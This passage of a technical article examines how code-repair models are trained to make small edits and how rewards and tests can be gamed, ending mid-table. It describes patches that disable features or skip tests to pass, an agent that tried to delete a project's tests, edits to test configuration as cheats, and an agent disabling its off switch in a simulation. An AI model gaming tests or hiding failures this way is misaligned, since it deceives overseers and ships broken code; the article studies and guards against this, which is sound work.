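A rewrite can also lose details that the author of the faulty program had worked out. One Python test function was meant to round halves away from zero, but its author had swapped the instructions for rounding up and rounding down. Swapping them back fixes it. The model trained only for correctness replaced the whole function with a shorter one, which rounds −14.5 to −14 instead of −15.

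### How PRepair trains for small edits

Ke and colleagues' remedy, PRepair, has two stages. In the first, the model makes its own training data. The researchers give it a task and a correct solution, and tell it to plant subtle bugs in the solution. It writes 32 versions, and they keep four, chosen so that the two most similar are as different as possible. They then discard any that still pass the tests, which leaves 10,242 faulty programs from 2,869 Python tasks and 11,200 from 3,033 Verilog tasks.

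In the second stage, the model tries to repair each faulty program eight times. A wrong repair earns 0. A correct repair *i* earns:

$$R_i = 1 - T\,\beta\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{D_i - \text{mean}(D)}{\text{std}(D)}\right)$$

*D<sub>i</sub>* is the repair's edit cost, and the mean and standard deviation cover only the correct repairs in the same group of eight. σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1, and β sets the size of the penalty. *T* is 1, which switches the penalty on, if the share of correct repairs in the group is at least α, and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.8, at least seven of the eight repairs must be correct before the penalty applies. This is meant to let the model learn to fix faults before it learns to fix them with small edits.

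With β = 0.05, every correct repair gets a reward of at least 0.95, so it always outranks a wrong one. The penalty depends only on how a repair compares with the others in its group, so the formula doesn't need a reference fix. But if all eight repairs are rewrites, the smallest rewrite gets the highest reward.

The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then subtracts each group's average reward from the rewards in that group and divides by their standard deviation. Training makes repairs with a positive score more likely and those with a negative score less likely.

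Suppose all eight attempts at the discount function pass, seven with the one-line `get` fix and one with the full rewrite. A correctness-only reward would give them all 1, and the model would learn nothing from the group. With the edit penalty, each small fix gets a normalized reward of about 0.4 and the rewrite gets about −2.6, so training strongly discourages the rewrite. The size of β makes no difference here, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it.

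If one of the small fixes had failed, the failure would get about −2.6. The rewrite would become positive, at 0.3, compared with 0.4 for the remaining small fixes, so training would reinforce it too. Most of the pressure towards small edits therefore comes from tasks that the model already solves every time.

### Results on Python and Verilog

To measure correctness and size together, Ke and colleagues define fix<sub>*p*</sub>@*k*. A repair counts if it passes the tests and its edit cost is at most *p* times that of the reference fix. The number *k* is how many attempts the model gets, and the score is the chance that at least one of them counts. If *c* of *n* sampled repairs count, the estimate is:

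$$\text{fix}_p@k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The better-known pass@*k* is the same measure without the size condition. In the five-line discount function, the `get` fix has an edit cost of 0.2 and the full rewrite has an edit cost of 1.4. The rewrite would count only if *p* were at least 7, but the researchers used values from 1 to 2.

The Python test consisted of 164 functions in which people had planted bugs, and the Verilog test of 352 programs in which models had. The table shows the results for one attempt, with *p* = 1, for models of 3 and 7 billion parameters:

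| Model and language | Passed: untrained | Tests-only reward | Edit penalty | Passed and minimal: untrained | Tests-only reward | Edit penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, Python | 53.8% | 80.5% | 79.1% | 33.7% | 34.3% | 68.0% |
| 7B, Python | 86.3% | 89.8% | 91.2% | 60.7% | 47.4% | 81.6% |
| 3B, Verilog | 45.9% | 47.9% | 52.6% | 34.1% | 18.6% | 37.4% |
| 7B, Verilog | 57.4% | 68.4% | 68.7% | 36.7% | 8.5% | 68.1% |

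In three of the four cases, the edit penalty slightly improved correctness as well as size, compared with the tests-only reward. On Verilog, almost every repair by the larger model that worked was also minimal. This result may slightly overstate how well the method works, because the test programs came from the same collection as the training tasks and models had inserted the faults in both.

On Python, the edit penalty reduced the share of tasks the smaller model solved at least once in ten attempts, a drop not visible in its single-attempt score. The untrained version solved 86.5% of the tasks, the version with the tests-only reward solved 88.4%, and the version with the edit penalty solved 81.1%. The edit penalty version's repairs had become more reliable but less varied. For a tool that generates many candidates and keeps one that passes, the untrained model would have been a better choice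 than the one with the edit penalty. On Verilog, the edit penalty raised the smaller model's ten-attempt score from 63.6% to 69.9%. The larger model's ten-attempt score changed by less than a point in either language.

Prompting was a weak substitute for training in these experiments. When Ke and colleagues asked GPT-4 for minimal changes to the Verilog programs, the share of repairs that were both correct and minimal rose from 2.3% to 22.1%, but the overall pass rate fell from 69.5% to 56.0%. Zhu and colleagues found that a similar request usually raised the pass rate, but they tested newer models, and only on Python, which is far more common in training data than Verilog.

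### Which parts of the reward matter?

The condition that a group must succeed often enough made almost no difference. Ke and colleagues varied the settings for the larger model on Python:

| Threshold α | Penalty β | Passed | Passed and minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (penalty always on) | 0.05 | 90.7% | 81.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 85.1% | 80.3% |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 91.2% | 81.6% |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 88.8% | 77.9% |
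| Penalty never on | none | 89.8% | 47.4% |

The first and third rows are nearly identical, although Ke and colleagues warn that too low a threshold makes a model neglect correctness. This is probably because the penalty is so small that a correct repair earns a higher reward than a wrong one with or without the threshold. A larger penalty reduced the pass rate without increasing the share of minimal repairs.

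Models trained with the edit penalty on one language also made smaller repairs in the other, and their correctness stayed stable. Training for correctness alone transferred poorly. After a model was trained this way on Python, its pass rate on Verilog fell from 57.1% to 48.8%, and its share of repairs that were both correct and minimal fell from 36.4% to 10.9%.

Small edits can also be faster to generate. Some coding assistants use the original program as a draft and have the model check several tokens at once, so the model writes faster when it keeps more of the draft. On Verilog, the edit penalty raised the larger model's speed from 24.3 to 28.2 tokens per second, while training for correctness alone reduced it to 15.9.

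### A reward that ranks some working repairs below failures

Zhu and colleagues, who measured over-editing in current models, also trained a model to avoid it. They started from Qwen3-4B, with 4 billion parameters, and 4,141 Python programs in which they had planted between one and ten faults. For a repair *M*, their reward is:

$$r(M) = \begin{cases} 0.1 - E & \text{if } M \text{ passes the tests} \\ -0.2 & \text{if it fails} \end{cases}$$

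*E* is the excess from their benchmark, so a passing repair as small as the known one earns 0.1. Once the excess is above 0.3, a passing repair earns less than a failed one. The full rewrite of the discount function, with an excess of 0.59, would earn −0.49, which is less than a repair that did not run would earn.

PRepair never ranks a correct repair below a wrong one, but Zhu and colleagues' reward can, so the two reflect different judgements about how bad over-editing is. If the only attempts that pass a hard task are rewrites with an excess of 0.5, Zhu and colleagues' reward gives them −0.4 and the failures −0.2, so training makes failure more likely. That should be rare when the researchers have planted the fault themselves and know that a small repair exists. Their reward also allows a large repair if the known one is equally large, but it penalises a valid alternative that is longer.

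They compared reinforcement learning with three other ways to train the same model:

- **Supervised training** teaches the model to reproduce the known minimal repairs.
- **Rejection sampling** has the model write eight repairs for each program, keeps those that pass, and trains it on the three with the smallest edits.
- **Preference training** uses the same eight repairs, and teaches the model to prefer the passing repair with the smallest edit to the one with the largest.

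They then tested each version on 400 programs with the kinds of fault used in training, and on programs with 20 other kinds, such as swapping `min` with `max` or `break` with `continue`. To check general coding ability, they used LiveCodeBench, the collection of algorithm problems, on which the untrained model scored 32.6%.

| Training | Seen faults: passed | Excess | Unseen faults: passed | Excess | Change on LiveCodeBench |
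|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 93.2% | 0.002 | 45.8% | −0.008 | −14.9 points |
| Rejection sampling | 78.2% | 0.100 | 78.0% | 0.107 | −6.9 points |
| Preference | 75.2% | 0.021 | 78.7% | 0.092 | −4.6 points |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 0.046 | 78.2% | 0.050 | +0.6 points |

After supervised training, the model looked almost perfect on the kinds of fault it had trained on, but it failed to repair more than half of the faults of new kinds. It had apparently learned to undo particular kinds of damage. Its edits for the new kinds were only slightly larger than necessary, but this means little because the measure covers only the repairs that passed.

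Preference training and reinforcement learning passed about equally often on unseen faults, differing by two programs in 400. But reinforcement learning left about half as much excess, and it was the only method that did not reduce general coding ability. It had used 16 attempts per program, while the other methods used eight. When Zhu and colleagues cut it to eight, it still passed 76.3% with an excess of 0.030.

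The clearest comparison with the untrained model comes from a second experiment, in which each program had exactly one fault. The untrained model had a pass rate of 74.5% and an excess editing score of 0.089. Reinforcement learning reduced the excess by almost three quarters, to 0.024, and left the pass rate about the same, at 75.3%. Preference training reduced the excess further, to 0.013, but its pass rate was only 64.0%.

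### Is making small edits a skill or a habit?

Zhu and colleagues also trained the model with parts of the reward missing. These are the results on unseen faults:

| Reward | Passed | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 73.5% | 0.189 |
| Edit size only | 77.5% | 0.070 |
| Edit size and code complexity | 77.0% | 0.151 |
| Correctness and edit size | 78.2% | 0.050 |

Rewarding correctness alone again produced the largest repairs. More surprisingly, rewarding edit size alone produced a higher pass rate. The researchers presumably still penalised failed repairs in that run, since otherwise the best strategy would have been to return the faulty program unchanged. They attributed the higher pass rate to their tasks, which were designed so that a correct repair is a small one. PRepair's training data has the same property. Results from such tasks are good evidence that a model can learn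 to make small repairs where small repairs are right, but they can't show how the training affects a model facing a fault with no small repair.

Another experiment suggests that the model was learning a habit more than a skill. A low-rank adapter leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, with more of them at higher ranks. With a rank-64 adapter, the model had a pass rate of 79.7% and an excess of 0.051, about the same as with full retraining. A rank of 16 was enough for the full pass rate, though the excess rose to 0.087. Such a small adjustment would probably not have been enough if small repairs required a new understanding of code. The result also fits the finding that a few words in a prompt can shrink a model's repairs.

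Training also made repairs smaller on real bugs in another language. Zhu and colleagues tested the trained models on Defects4J bugs confined to a single Java method. The 4-billion-parameter model's average repair shrank from 51.9 to 35.3 changed tokens, and its pass rate went from 7.4% to 7.0%. A 14-billion-parameter version went from 40.3 to 34.5 tokens, and from 14.9% to 14.5%. The pass rates fell only slightly, but they were so low that these repairs probably represent the easiest bugs.

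### Learning from real corrections

Two other projects trained models on real programmers' mistakes. In *Less is More*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) paired failed submissions to programming problems with later submissions by the same person that passed. They kept only pairs of similar programs, about 52,000 in all. Their system, AdaPatcher, uses two models. The first runs the program on a failing test and uses a record of how the variables changed to mark the lines that are probably faulty. The second is trained to repair the program using those marks, and then gets preference training that favours small edits.

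With the 7-billion-parameter model CodeLlama in both roles, AdaPatcher repaired 32.0% of the test programs, and 57.2% of the lines in its output came from the original. With ordinary supervised training, the same model repaired 28.1%, and 51.2% of its output lines came from the original. But the preference training contributed almost nothing to this improvement. Without it, AdaPatcher repaired 32.1%, with 56.8% of lines from the original. Each preference pair set a correct repair with few changes against an incorrect one with many, so the model could have learned to prefer correct repairs without learning much about size.

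Most of the gain came from showing the repairer which lines were wrong, apparently because this left less need to rewrite the others. The researchers also gave the first model's marks to GPT-4o, which they had not trained. Its success rate rose from 62.8% to 67.6%, and the share of original lines rose from 27.4% to 48.7%. The share of its repairs that broke a previously passing test fell from 34.7% to 12.8%.

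Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *PAFT*, changed supervised training itself. Such training normally gives every token of the correct answer the same importance, although in a repair most of the answer is a copy of the faulty program. PAFT lines up the two programs, finds the tokens that the fix keeps, and gives them extra weight. If *p<sub>t</sub>* is the probability that the model assigns to the correct token at position *t*, training minimises:

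$$L = \frac{\sum_t w_t\,(-\ln p_t)}{\sum_t w_t}, \qquad w_t = \begin{cases} 2 & \text{if the fix keeps the token} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the discount function, only the few tokens that turn `RATES[code]` into `RATES.get(code, 0)` would have a weight of 1. Yang and colleagues trained three models on 1,535 pairs of faulty and corrected programs from a collection made for programming tutors. They then tested the models on Defects4J, where they measured size by the number of characters changed:

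| Model | Passed: untrained | Ordinary training | PAFT | Characters changed: untrained | Ordinary training | PAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 9.7% | 10.2% | 13.0% | 191 | 102 | 69 |
| OpenCoder-8B | 7.9% | 6.8% | 10.1% | 138 | 110 | 79 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 5.8% | 6.1% | 10.1% | 143 | 94 | 81 |

PAFT improved both measures for all three models, but each average covers only the bugs that version repaired, so the averages are based on different sets of bugs. Besides using weights, PAFT trains the model on the text of the request as well as the answer, and presents small repairs before large ones. For DeepSeek-Coder, these two changes alone raised the pass rate to 8.3% but also increased the average edit to 111 characters. Adding the weights raised the pass rate to 10.1% and reduced the average edit to 81 characters. Raising the weight from 2 to 4 undid most of the benefit,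 perhaps because the model then learned too little about the tokens it had to change.

Supervised training worked here, although it had failed on unseen faults in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. The most likely reason is that the training examples in that experiment reversed a short list of mechanical faults, while the tutoring examples contain whatever mistakes people made, with corrections that have a median size of 11 lines.

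### From single functions to whole projects

All four projects trained models of at most 14 billion parameters to repair one function or one file at a time, and two of them used only planted faults. A coding agent works on a whole project over many steps and uses a much larger model, and the rewards described for training such agents usually ignore edit size. According to the survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), most of this training relies on running the tests. *Li²SAO* (2026), a typical example, restores the protected test files and then applies the all-or-nothing reward. An agent gains nothing by skipping a protected test, but the reward doesn't penalize a rewrite either. *Socratic-SWE* (2026) adds partial credit for the share of each kind of test that passes.

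One exception is SWE-RL, which rewards a patch for resembling the human fix. This indirectly penalises unnecessary edits, but also good repairs that differ from the human one. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) rejected that approach and used test results, on the grounds that they leave the model fewer shortcuts.

An alternative to training is to shrink patches after the agent writes them. *TRIM* (Mathai, Maniatis and colleagues, 2026) describes a Linux repair in which an agent changed 21 lines although only three were necessary. Its program removes groups of edits, reruns the tests, and keeps each removal that doesn't worsen the results. It eliminated 17.9% to 32.9% of the changed lines, depending on the agent, with almost no loss of correctness. Asking a model to tidy up the patch is riskier. In *Refine After Generation* (2026), doing so lost 42 to 50 solved tasks out of 500 for each of three agents.

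Whether trimming is enough depends on where the extra code comes from. Mathai and colleagues blame the agent's search, in which it tries an idea, abandons it and leaves the remains in the patch. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) reached a different conclusion in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, which studied 7,660 successful runs by 18 models. They undid each block of a patch in turn and reran the tests to see whether the task needed it. On SWE-bench Verified, agents wrote 83% of the 3,987 unneeded blocks while constructing the fix itself, and only 154 while exploring or debugging. The disagreement is partly about labels, since Mathai and colleagues count an abandoned attempt at a fix as search. But Goel and colleagues also found that most of the unneeded code was already in the patch when the agent's own tests first passed. This suggests that it comes from how the model writes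 a fix, which training could change.

Penalizing the size of the whole patch would be a crude way to make repairs smaller, though. On SWE-bench Verified, the typical agent changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers did, but 61% of the edits that the task did not strictly need were in test files and another 13% were documentation. The added tests were useful, catching 68% of the bugs that the researchers planted in the repaired programs. An agent trained to keep its diff short might stop writing tests before it stopped rewriting code. In the code itself, only about 11% of an agent's edited blocks were unneeded, a slightly smaller share than in the developers' own patches.

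Goel and colleagues propose cleaning the training data instead, by removing from the example patches every block that isn't needed to pass the tests. They have not tried this, and the results would depend heavily on the tests. Judged by the benchmark's tests alone, a third of the code blocks in the developers' patches are unneeded, but the developers presumably had a reason for most of them.

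## Does a preference for small edits prevent removal?

Zhu and colleagues designed their reward to discourage over-editing, not removal. But it defines a preference for small edits precisely, so applying it to the discount function can show how such a preference affects a removal patch. A passing patch earns 0.1 minus its excess edit distance over the known fix, which here is the fix with `get`. A failing patch earns −0.2. The faulty function body has 26 tokens, ignoring layout.

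The table includes two more removals. The early-return patch inserts `return t` above the `if`, so the discount line never runs. The deleted-branch patch removes both the `if` and the discount line. The last column shows each patch's score after the shop adds the test `total([10, 20], "HALF") == 15`.

| Patch | Tokens changed | Distance | Reward, Tests 1 and 2 | Reward with the HALF test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
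| Early return | 2 | 0.071 | 0.229 | −0.200 |
| Correct fix with `if code in RATES:` | 3 | 0.115 | 0.185 | 0.185 |
| Special case | 4 | 0.133 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Disabled branch | 4 | 0.154 | 0.146 | −0.200 |
| Correct fix with `get` | 6 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Deleted branch | 18 | 0.692 | −0.392 | −0.200 |
| Full rewrite | 30 | 0.789 | −0.489 | −0.489 |

With the early return, the disabled branch or the deleted branch, customers pay full price whatever discount code they enter. With the original two tests, the deleted branch scores lower than a failed repair, while the early return scores higher than either correct fix. The penalty lowers the score when an edit deletes a feature's text, but hardly lowers it when the edit leaves the text in place and makes it unreachable.

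A preference for small edits does deter large deletions. A function reduced to `return 30` passes both tests but changes 25 tokens and earns −0.66. But if the scoring counted a skipped test as a pass, skipping a test would earn 0.300, the maximum, because it leaves the program unchanged.

The choice of reference fix does not change this order. If the reference were the fix with `in`, every passing patch would lose the same 0.085.

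Training would teach the model the same preference. Of the 100 attempts imagined earlier, 2 fix the code, 6 disable the branch and 92 fail. Zhu and colleagues' method subtracts the average reward from each attempt's reward, which leaves 0.273 for a fix with `get` and 0.319 for a disabled branch. A reward for correctness alone would have been the same for both. The effect is worse once the model always passes. If half its attempts use `get` and half disable the branch, the fix gets −0.023 and the removal 0.023, so training makes the correct fix less likely.

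Ke and colleagues' penalty counts lines instead of tokens. The disabled branch, the special case and both correct fixes change one line each, and the early return adds one, so all five get the same penalty. The penalty would therefore neither favour nor discourage the small removals.

The HALF test stops all three removals but not the special case, which still earns more than the `get` fix.

### Small edits with large effects

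DirectFix's makers and the survey *Program Repair* (2022) both favour small patches because these are less likely to disturb correct behaviour. That may well be true of edits in general, but a repair tool looks for edits that make a failing test pass, and disabling the failing code is often one of the smallest.

Disabling a large feature with an early return also takes no more tokens than disabling a small one. Adding two tokens to a body of *n* tokens gives a distance of 2/(*n* + 2), which is 0.071 for the discount function and 0.002 for a function of 1,000 tokens. The penalty therefore shrinks as the early return disables more code, whereas the penalty for deleting code outright grows with the amount removed.

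Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair*, give an example from a Java library that draws charts. Drawing a chart without a dataset crashed the program. The removal-only tool jKali inserted `if (true) return;` at the top of the drawing method, so the method no longer drew anything. The patch passed both the test that had failed and a related test that already passed, because both checked only that drawing raised no exception.

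Nearly all of GenProg's plausible patches, and all of Kali's, amounted to a single deletion, so a preference for small patches would have ruled out few of them.

The training studies are more encouraging, but their tasks offered few opportunities to remove code instead of fixing it. Half of Zhu and colleagues' test faults in BigCodeBench needed only a single-token edit, so no removal could be smaller than the fix. When a fault is that small and the tests are reasonably good, the smallest passing patch is probably the right one.

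On unseen kinds of fault, 8.5% of passing repairs across the training methods were smaller than the known fix, rising to 21.3% after supervised training. Many of these may be neater fixes, but the reward would be higher for all of them, whatever the reason they were smaller.

These experiments provide no evidence about test tampering, because the models returned only a function's code and could not edit the tests. An agent that can edit test files can skip a test by adding one line, so a preference for small edits would not obviously discourage this.

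### Charging more for deletions

If the trouble is that removal is cheap, one could make deleted code cost more than added code. Suppose each added token costs 1 and each token lost from the original costs *w*, with a substitution counting as one of each:

| Patch | Tokens added | Tokens lost | Cost if *w* = 1 | Cost if *w* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early return | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Special case | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
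| Correct fix with `in` | 2 | 3 | 5 | 11 |
| Disabled branch | 1 | 4 | 5 | 13 |
| Correct fix with `get` | 6 | 2 | 8 | 12 |
| Deleted branch | 0 | 18 | 18 | 54 |

Once *w* exceeds 2.5, the disabled branch has a larger penalty than either correct fix. But the early return and the special case remove no tokens, so changing *w* doesn't affect their penalties.

A complete ban on deletion does not fully prevent removal either. In *Anti-patterns in Search-Based Program Repair*, Tan, Yoshida and colleagues (2016) built a version of GenProg that could not delete code, but it sometimes inserted an early return that skipped many lines.

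Penalizing deletions hinders large changes when they are needed. Replacing a bad design or retiring a feature that nobody wants means deleting most of the old code. The penalty can also hinder small repairs, since the two bugs that GenProg fixed correctly both required deletions.

The penalty for editing some files can be infinite, which forbids those edits. A repairer that cannot change the test files cannot skip Test 2, but it can still make any edit to the program. It also cannot correct a faulty test, such as those that led to nine of jKali's removals.

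### Banning particular edits

Tan and colleagues proposed forbidding particular edits. They inspected the patches that GenProg and SPR had produced for the GenProg benchmark, looking for features that the wrong ones shared. GenProg's wrong patches often deleted an `if` statement (28%), while SPR's often inserted a condition that could never be true (39%). The team used such features to draw up seven bans, which they called anti-patterns.

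Five of the seven rules forbid a patch from deleting an exit or error call, a control statement such as an `if` or a loop, the only statement in a block, an assignment that a later `if` depends on, or the update to a loop's counter. The other two forbid inserting an early exit or a condition that is always true or always false.

In the discount function, these bans would block the deleted branch, the early return and the disabled branch. They would also block a special case written as an early return. They would not block the special case that adds `and code != "OLD"` to the condition, because that condition is sometimes true and sometimes false. They also would not stop a repairer from replacing `RATES[code]` with `0`. That edit deletes no statement and passes both tests, but makes every discount zero. It changes four tokens, the same number as the disabled branch.

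Tan and colleagues added the bans to both repair programs, GenProg and SPR, and ran them on 86 bugs in 12 C programs. With the bans, GenProg's patches removed less functionality for 19 bugs and SPR's for 10. But when the bans blocked one wrong patch, the search usually found another, so most bugs that had a wrong patch still had one. With one patch counted per bug, GenProg's wrong patches fell from 73 to 70 and SPR's from 59 to 57.

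The bans did reduce the number of patches a programmer would have to read. SPR can offer several patches for one bug, and on four of the programs its total fell from 87 to 54. All 33 removed patches were wrong. In Java, *Anti patterns for Java Automated Program Repair Tools* reports a drop from 67 plausible patches to 29 across 14 bugs.

The bans changed the number of correct patches only slightly. SPR gained one, for a total of 13. GenProg went from three to two, because the right repair for one PHP bug was to delete an `if` statement. *Validation of Automatically Generated Patches* (2019) is less favourable, concluding from its own trial that the bans tend to have "some destructive effects". They are at least quick to apply, since most only require matching text.

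A ban doesn't limit the size of a change, so it works better than a size penalty when a program needs a large one, provided the change doesn't involve a forbidden edit. A large change often will, because replacing an old branch or loop means deleting it. Tan and colleagues wrote the bans for repair programs that make one or two edits from a short list. A language model can remove a feature in many more ways, as the zeroed rate suggests, so a fixed list will probably block a smaller share of its removals.

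### Comparing what the programs do

Another approach is to run the original and patched programs on the same inputs and compare their behaviour. The simplest rule is to prefer the patch that changes behaviour least, but in the discount function this rule favours the special case. Xiong and colleagues cite an earlier study by Yu and colleagues, which filtered patches by their total effect on generated tests and found that this did not make repair programs more accurate.

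Xiong and colleagues therefore set different requirements for different tests. A correct patch should barely change how the program runs on a passing test, and should change how it runs on a failing one. They record the statements that run, in order, and compare two such sequences *a* and *b*:

$$\text{distance}(a,b) = 1 - \frac{|\text{LCS}(a,b)|}{\max(|a|,|b|)}$$

LCS, the longest common subsequence, is the longest sequence that can be made from both *a* and *b* by deleting items. The check rejects a patch if its largest distance on the passing tests is at least 0.25, or is at least as large as its average distance on the failing tests.

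The patch that skips the test fails the second condition because the program has not changed and both distances are zero. The early return fails the check too. On Test 1 the original runs three statements, but the patched version runs only one of them and then the new `return`, so the distance is 0.67.

The patch that disables the branch passes the check if Tests 1 and 2 are the only tests, because the patched program runs the same statements as before on Test 1. To expose such patches, the check generates new inputs. The correct outputs for these are unknown, so the check treats an input as passing if the original program's run on it is more like its run on a passing test than on a failing one.

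The check would accept the disabled branch even if it were given a basket with the code HALF. The original runs four statements on that basket and the patched version runs three of them, a distance of exactly 0.25, which would be just enough to reject the patch. But the check discards inputs that tie, and in a function this short, the original's run on HALF is equally far from its runs on Test 1 and Test 2, counting the line that crashes.

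Two other bad patches would go undetected in a function of any length. The patch that zeroes the rate runs the same statements on HALF as the original did, and only the value of `t` is wrong. Comparing variable values as well as statements would catch it. The patch that adds a special case preserves everything that worked, so no measure of lost behaviour can detect it.

Xiong and colleagues tested their check, which compares test runs, on 139 patches that six Java repair programs had produced for real bugs. It rejected 62 of the 110 incorrect patches and none of the 29 correct ones. Correct patches changed the runs of passing tests by an average of 0.02, compared with 0.25 for incorrect ones. The check missed almost half of jKali's incorrect patches, all of which were removals, rejecting 9 of 17.

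The seven bans, applied to the same patches, rejected 27 incorrect ones and one correct one. The behaviour check had rejected only 13 of those 27, so the two methods apparently find rather different kinds of mistake. Together they would have rejected 76 of the 110 incorrect patches and one correct patch.

The check usually took five to ten minutes per patch, which is acceptable for a finished repair but slow for training, where a model may make many thousands of attempts. It can also reject a large, correct repair, because a new algorithm may give the same answers by running entirely different statements. When Xiong and colleagues tried the check on developers' own fixes, it rejected some of them. Comparing outputs instead of statements would avoid this problem.

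### Impact measures

AI safety researchers have studied the more general problem of how to make an agent complete a task without causing damage that nobody thought to forbid. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) includes the example of an agent told to eliminate a computer virus, which it should do without deleting files unnecessarily.

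Their agent earns the reward for its task minus a penalty for its impact:

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here *s* is the actual state of the world, *s*′ is a baseline state to compare it with, *d* measures the difference and β sets the size of the penalty. For *d*, they propose relative reachability. Write *R*(*x*; *y*) for how easily the agent can get from state *x* to state *y*, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *S* for the set of all states. Then:

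$$d_{RR}(s;\, s') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{y \in S} \max\big(R(s';\, y) - R(s;\, y),\ 0\big)$$

Relative reachability penalizes the agent for each state that has become harder to reach than it would have been from the baseline. It penalizes breaking a hundred vases more than breaking one, whereas a simpler penalty that depends only on whether the agent can still get back to the baseline is the same in both cases.

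Turner and colleagues proposed a related measure, attainable utility, which uses a set of possible goals instead of states. It penalizes any increase or decrease in how well the agent could achieve each goal.

Applied directly to source code, relative reachability would do little. A programmer using version control can undo any edit, so no version of the program ever becomes unreachable. The measure makes more sense if it covers what customers can do with the checkout. Take four requests, each for a basket of 10 and 20, with no code, HALF, OLD and GONE. The original handles the first two properly. One can charge a patch either for the share of requests it spoils, or for the share whose outcome it changes in either direction:

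| Patch | Requests spoiled | Requests repaired | Charge for losses only | Charge for all changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct fix (either) | none | OLD, GONE | 0 | 0.50 |
| Disabled branch | HALF | OLD, GONE | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Special case | none | OLD | 0 | 0.25 |
| Skipped test | none | none | 0 | 0 |

Penalizing only losses singles out the disabled branch, and would do the same for the early return and the zeroed rate. Penalizing all changes ranks the correct fix below the special case and the skipped test, because it counts improvements as impact. Krakovna and colleagues note that, in their own measures too, penalizing all changes can hinder desirable ones.

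But penalizing only losses would also miss some harmful edits, such as the deletion of libtiff's safety check, which took nothing away from ordinary users but let attackers in. Krakovna and colleagues saw something similar in a small simulated world where the agent could disable its own off switch. When they used a baseline in which the agent does nothing, penalizing all changes prevented the agent from disabling the switch, but penalizing only losses did not.

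The baseline also matters. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. In one of the simulations, an agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer could eat it. A coding agent with this baseline might undo a colleague's work on the same project. If the baseline is what would have happened without the agent, the agent may complete the task and then reverse it. One agent earned its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then put the vase back because it would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

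Krakovna and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing the consequences of each action over time with those of doing nothing at that step. With that baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both performed well in the sushi, vase and box-pushing simulations. These were tiny grid worlds, and the researchers do not present the method as a complete solution.

The penalty's weight, β, must be large enough that an agent walks around a vase but small enough that it still breaks eggs to make an omelette. An all-or-nothing test reward gives the same reward for correcting a typo as for replacing a module, so if the penalty is on edit size, a β large enough to prevent careless damage may also prevent the replacement. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the size of the known fix, but outside an experiment nobody knows the fix in advance. If the penalty is on lost requests,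 the problem mostly disappears, because a rewrite of any size incurs no penalty as long as every request that worked still works.

Someone still has to decide which requests to count. Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is impractical for anything much larger than a grid world, so Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a representative set and giving more weight to the states that people value. For a checkout, this would be a set of pass-to-pass tests, each pairing a representative request with the response that should stay the same. The shop lacks the test for a basket with the code HALF.

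## How should a repair task be worded, and who may change the tests?

The shop can also ask explicitly for a working discount, since no test checks for one. "Make the failing tests pass" mentions neither the discount nor the customers who use it, and an agent may take the phrase more literally than the shop intends.

In *that time it tried to delete all my tests*, Jesse (2026), a developer, describes an agent that tried to delete a project's tests. Jesse's standing instructions said that the agent was responsible for all tests and that even one failing test was akin to project failure. When Jesse asked five sessions of the model why it had tried to delete them, four gave nearly the same answer, that the instructions had made it anxious about failing tests and that tests that don't exist can't fail. Jesse retells this from memory, and a model's account of its own motives is weak evidence,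 but it is true that an empty test suite has no failing tests.

### A request for the discount function

A better request names the behaviour to restore, the behaviour to keep, what the agent may change, and what to do if a test is wrong. For the checkout it might read:

1. **Restore.** A customer who enters any code that is not in `RATES` pays the full price of the basket, without a crash. Test 2 is one example.
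2. **Keep.** Every code in `RATES` still takes off its discount. A basket without a code still costs the sum of its prices.
3. **Change.** Edit only the function `total`, and no more of it than the repair needs. You may add tests. Do not edit, skip or delete existing tests, or change the settings that decide which tests run.
4. **If a test is wrong.** This description takes priority over the tests. If a test contradicts it, leave that test failing, do not fit the code to it, and report the conflict. Such a report is an acceptable result.

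| Clause | Responses it excludes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Restore | Special case, skipped test | The code GONE still crashes the checkout |
| Keep | Disabled branch | HALF no longer takes anything off |
| Change | Skipped test, full rewrite | One edits a test, and the other replaces four lines where one would do |
| If a test is wrong | None | Tests 1 and 2 both agree with the description |

The one-line fix with `get` satisfies all four clauses. The Restore clause covers every unknown code, whereas Test 2 covers only OLD, so Restore excludes the special case. Restore and Keep also require the program to do something, so an empty program no longer meets the request. The limit on edit size would not have excluded disabling the branch, which changes only four tokens.

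The Change clause mentions settings because an agent can stop a test from running without editing the test file. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a small coding agent, lists edits to pytest's configuration files among the cheats to look for.

The last clause matters if, for example, someone has mistyped Test 2 so that it expects 31. Without that clause, an agent that isn't allowed to edit the test can pass it only by making the program overcharge a customer who uses the code OLD.

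These clauses make the bad responses wrong, but an agent can still ignore them. How often agents do so is a matter for experiment.

### What stricter wording achieved

Zhong and colleagues compared four prompt wordings on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks in *ImpossibleBench*, where any pass counts as cheating. All four included an instruction not to modify the tests.

| Wording | What else it asked for |
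|---|---|
| A | Follow the specification and pass all the tests |
| B | Follow the specification |
| C | Follow the specification, examine the tests critically and explain any flaws, because a correct program matters more than passing a flawed test |
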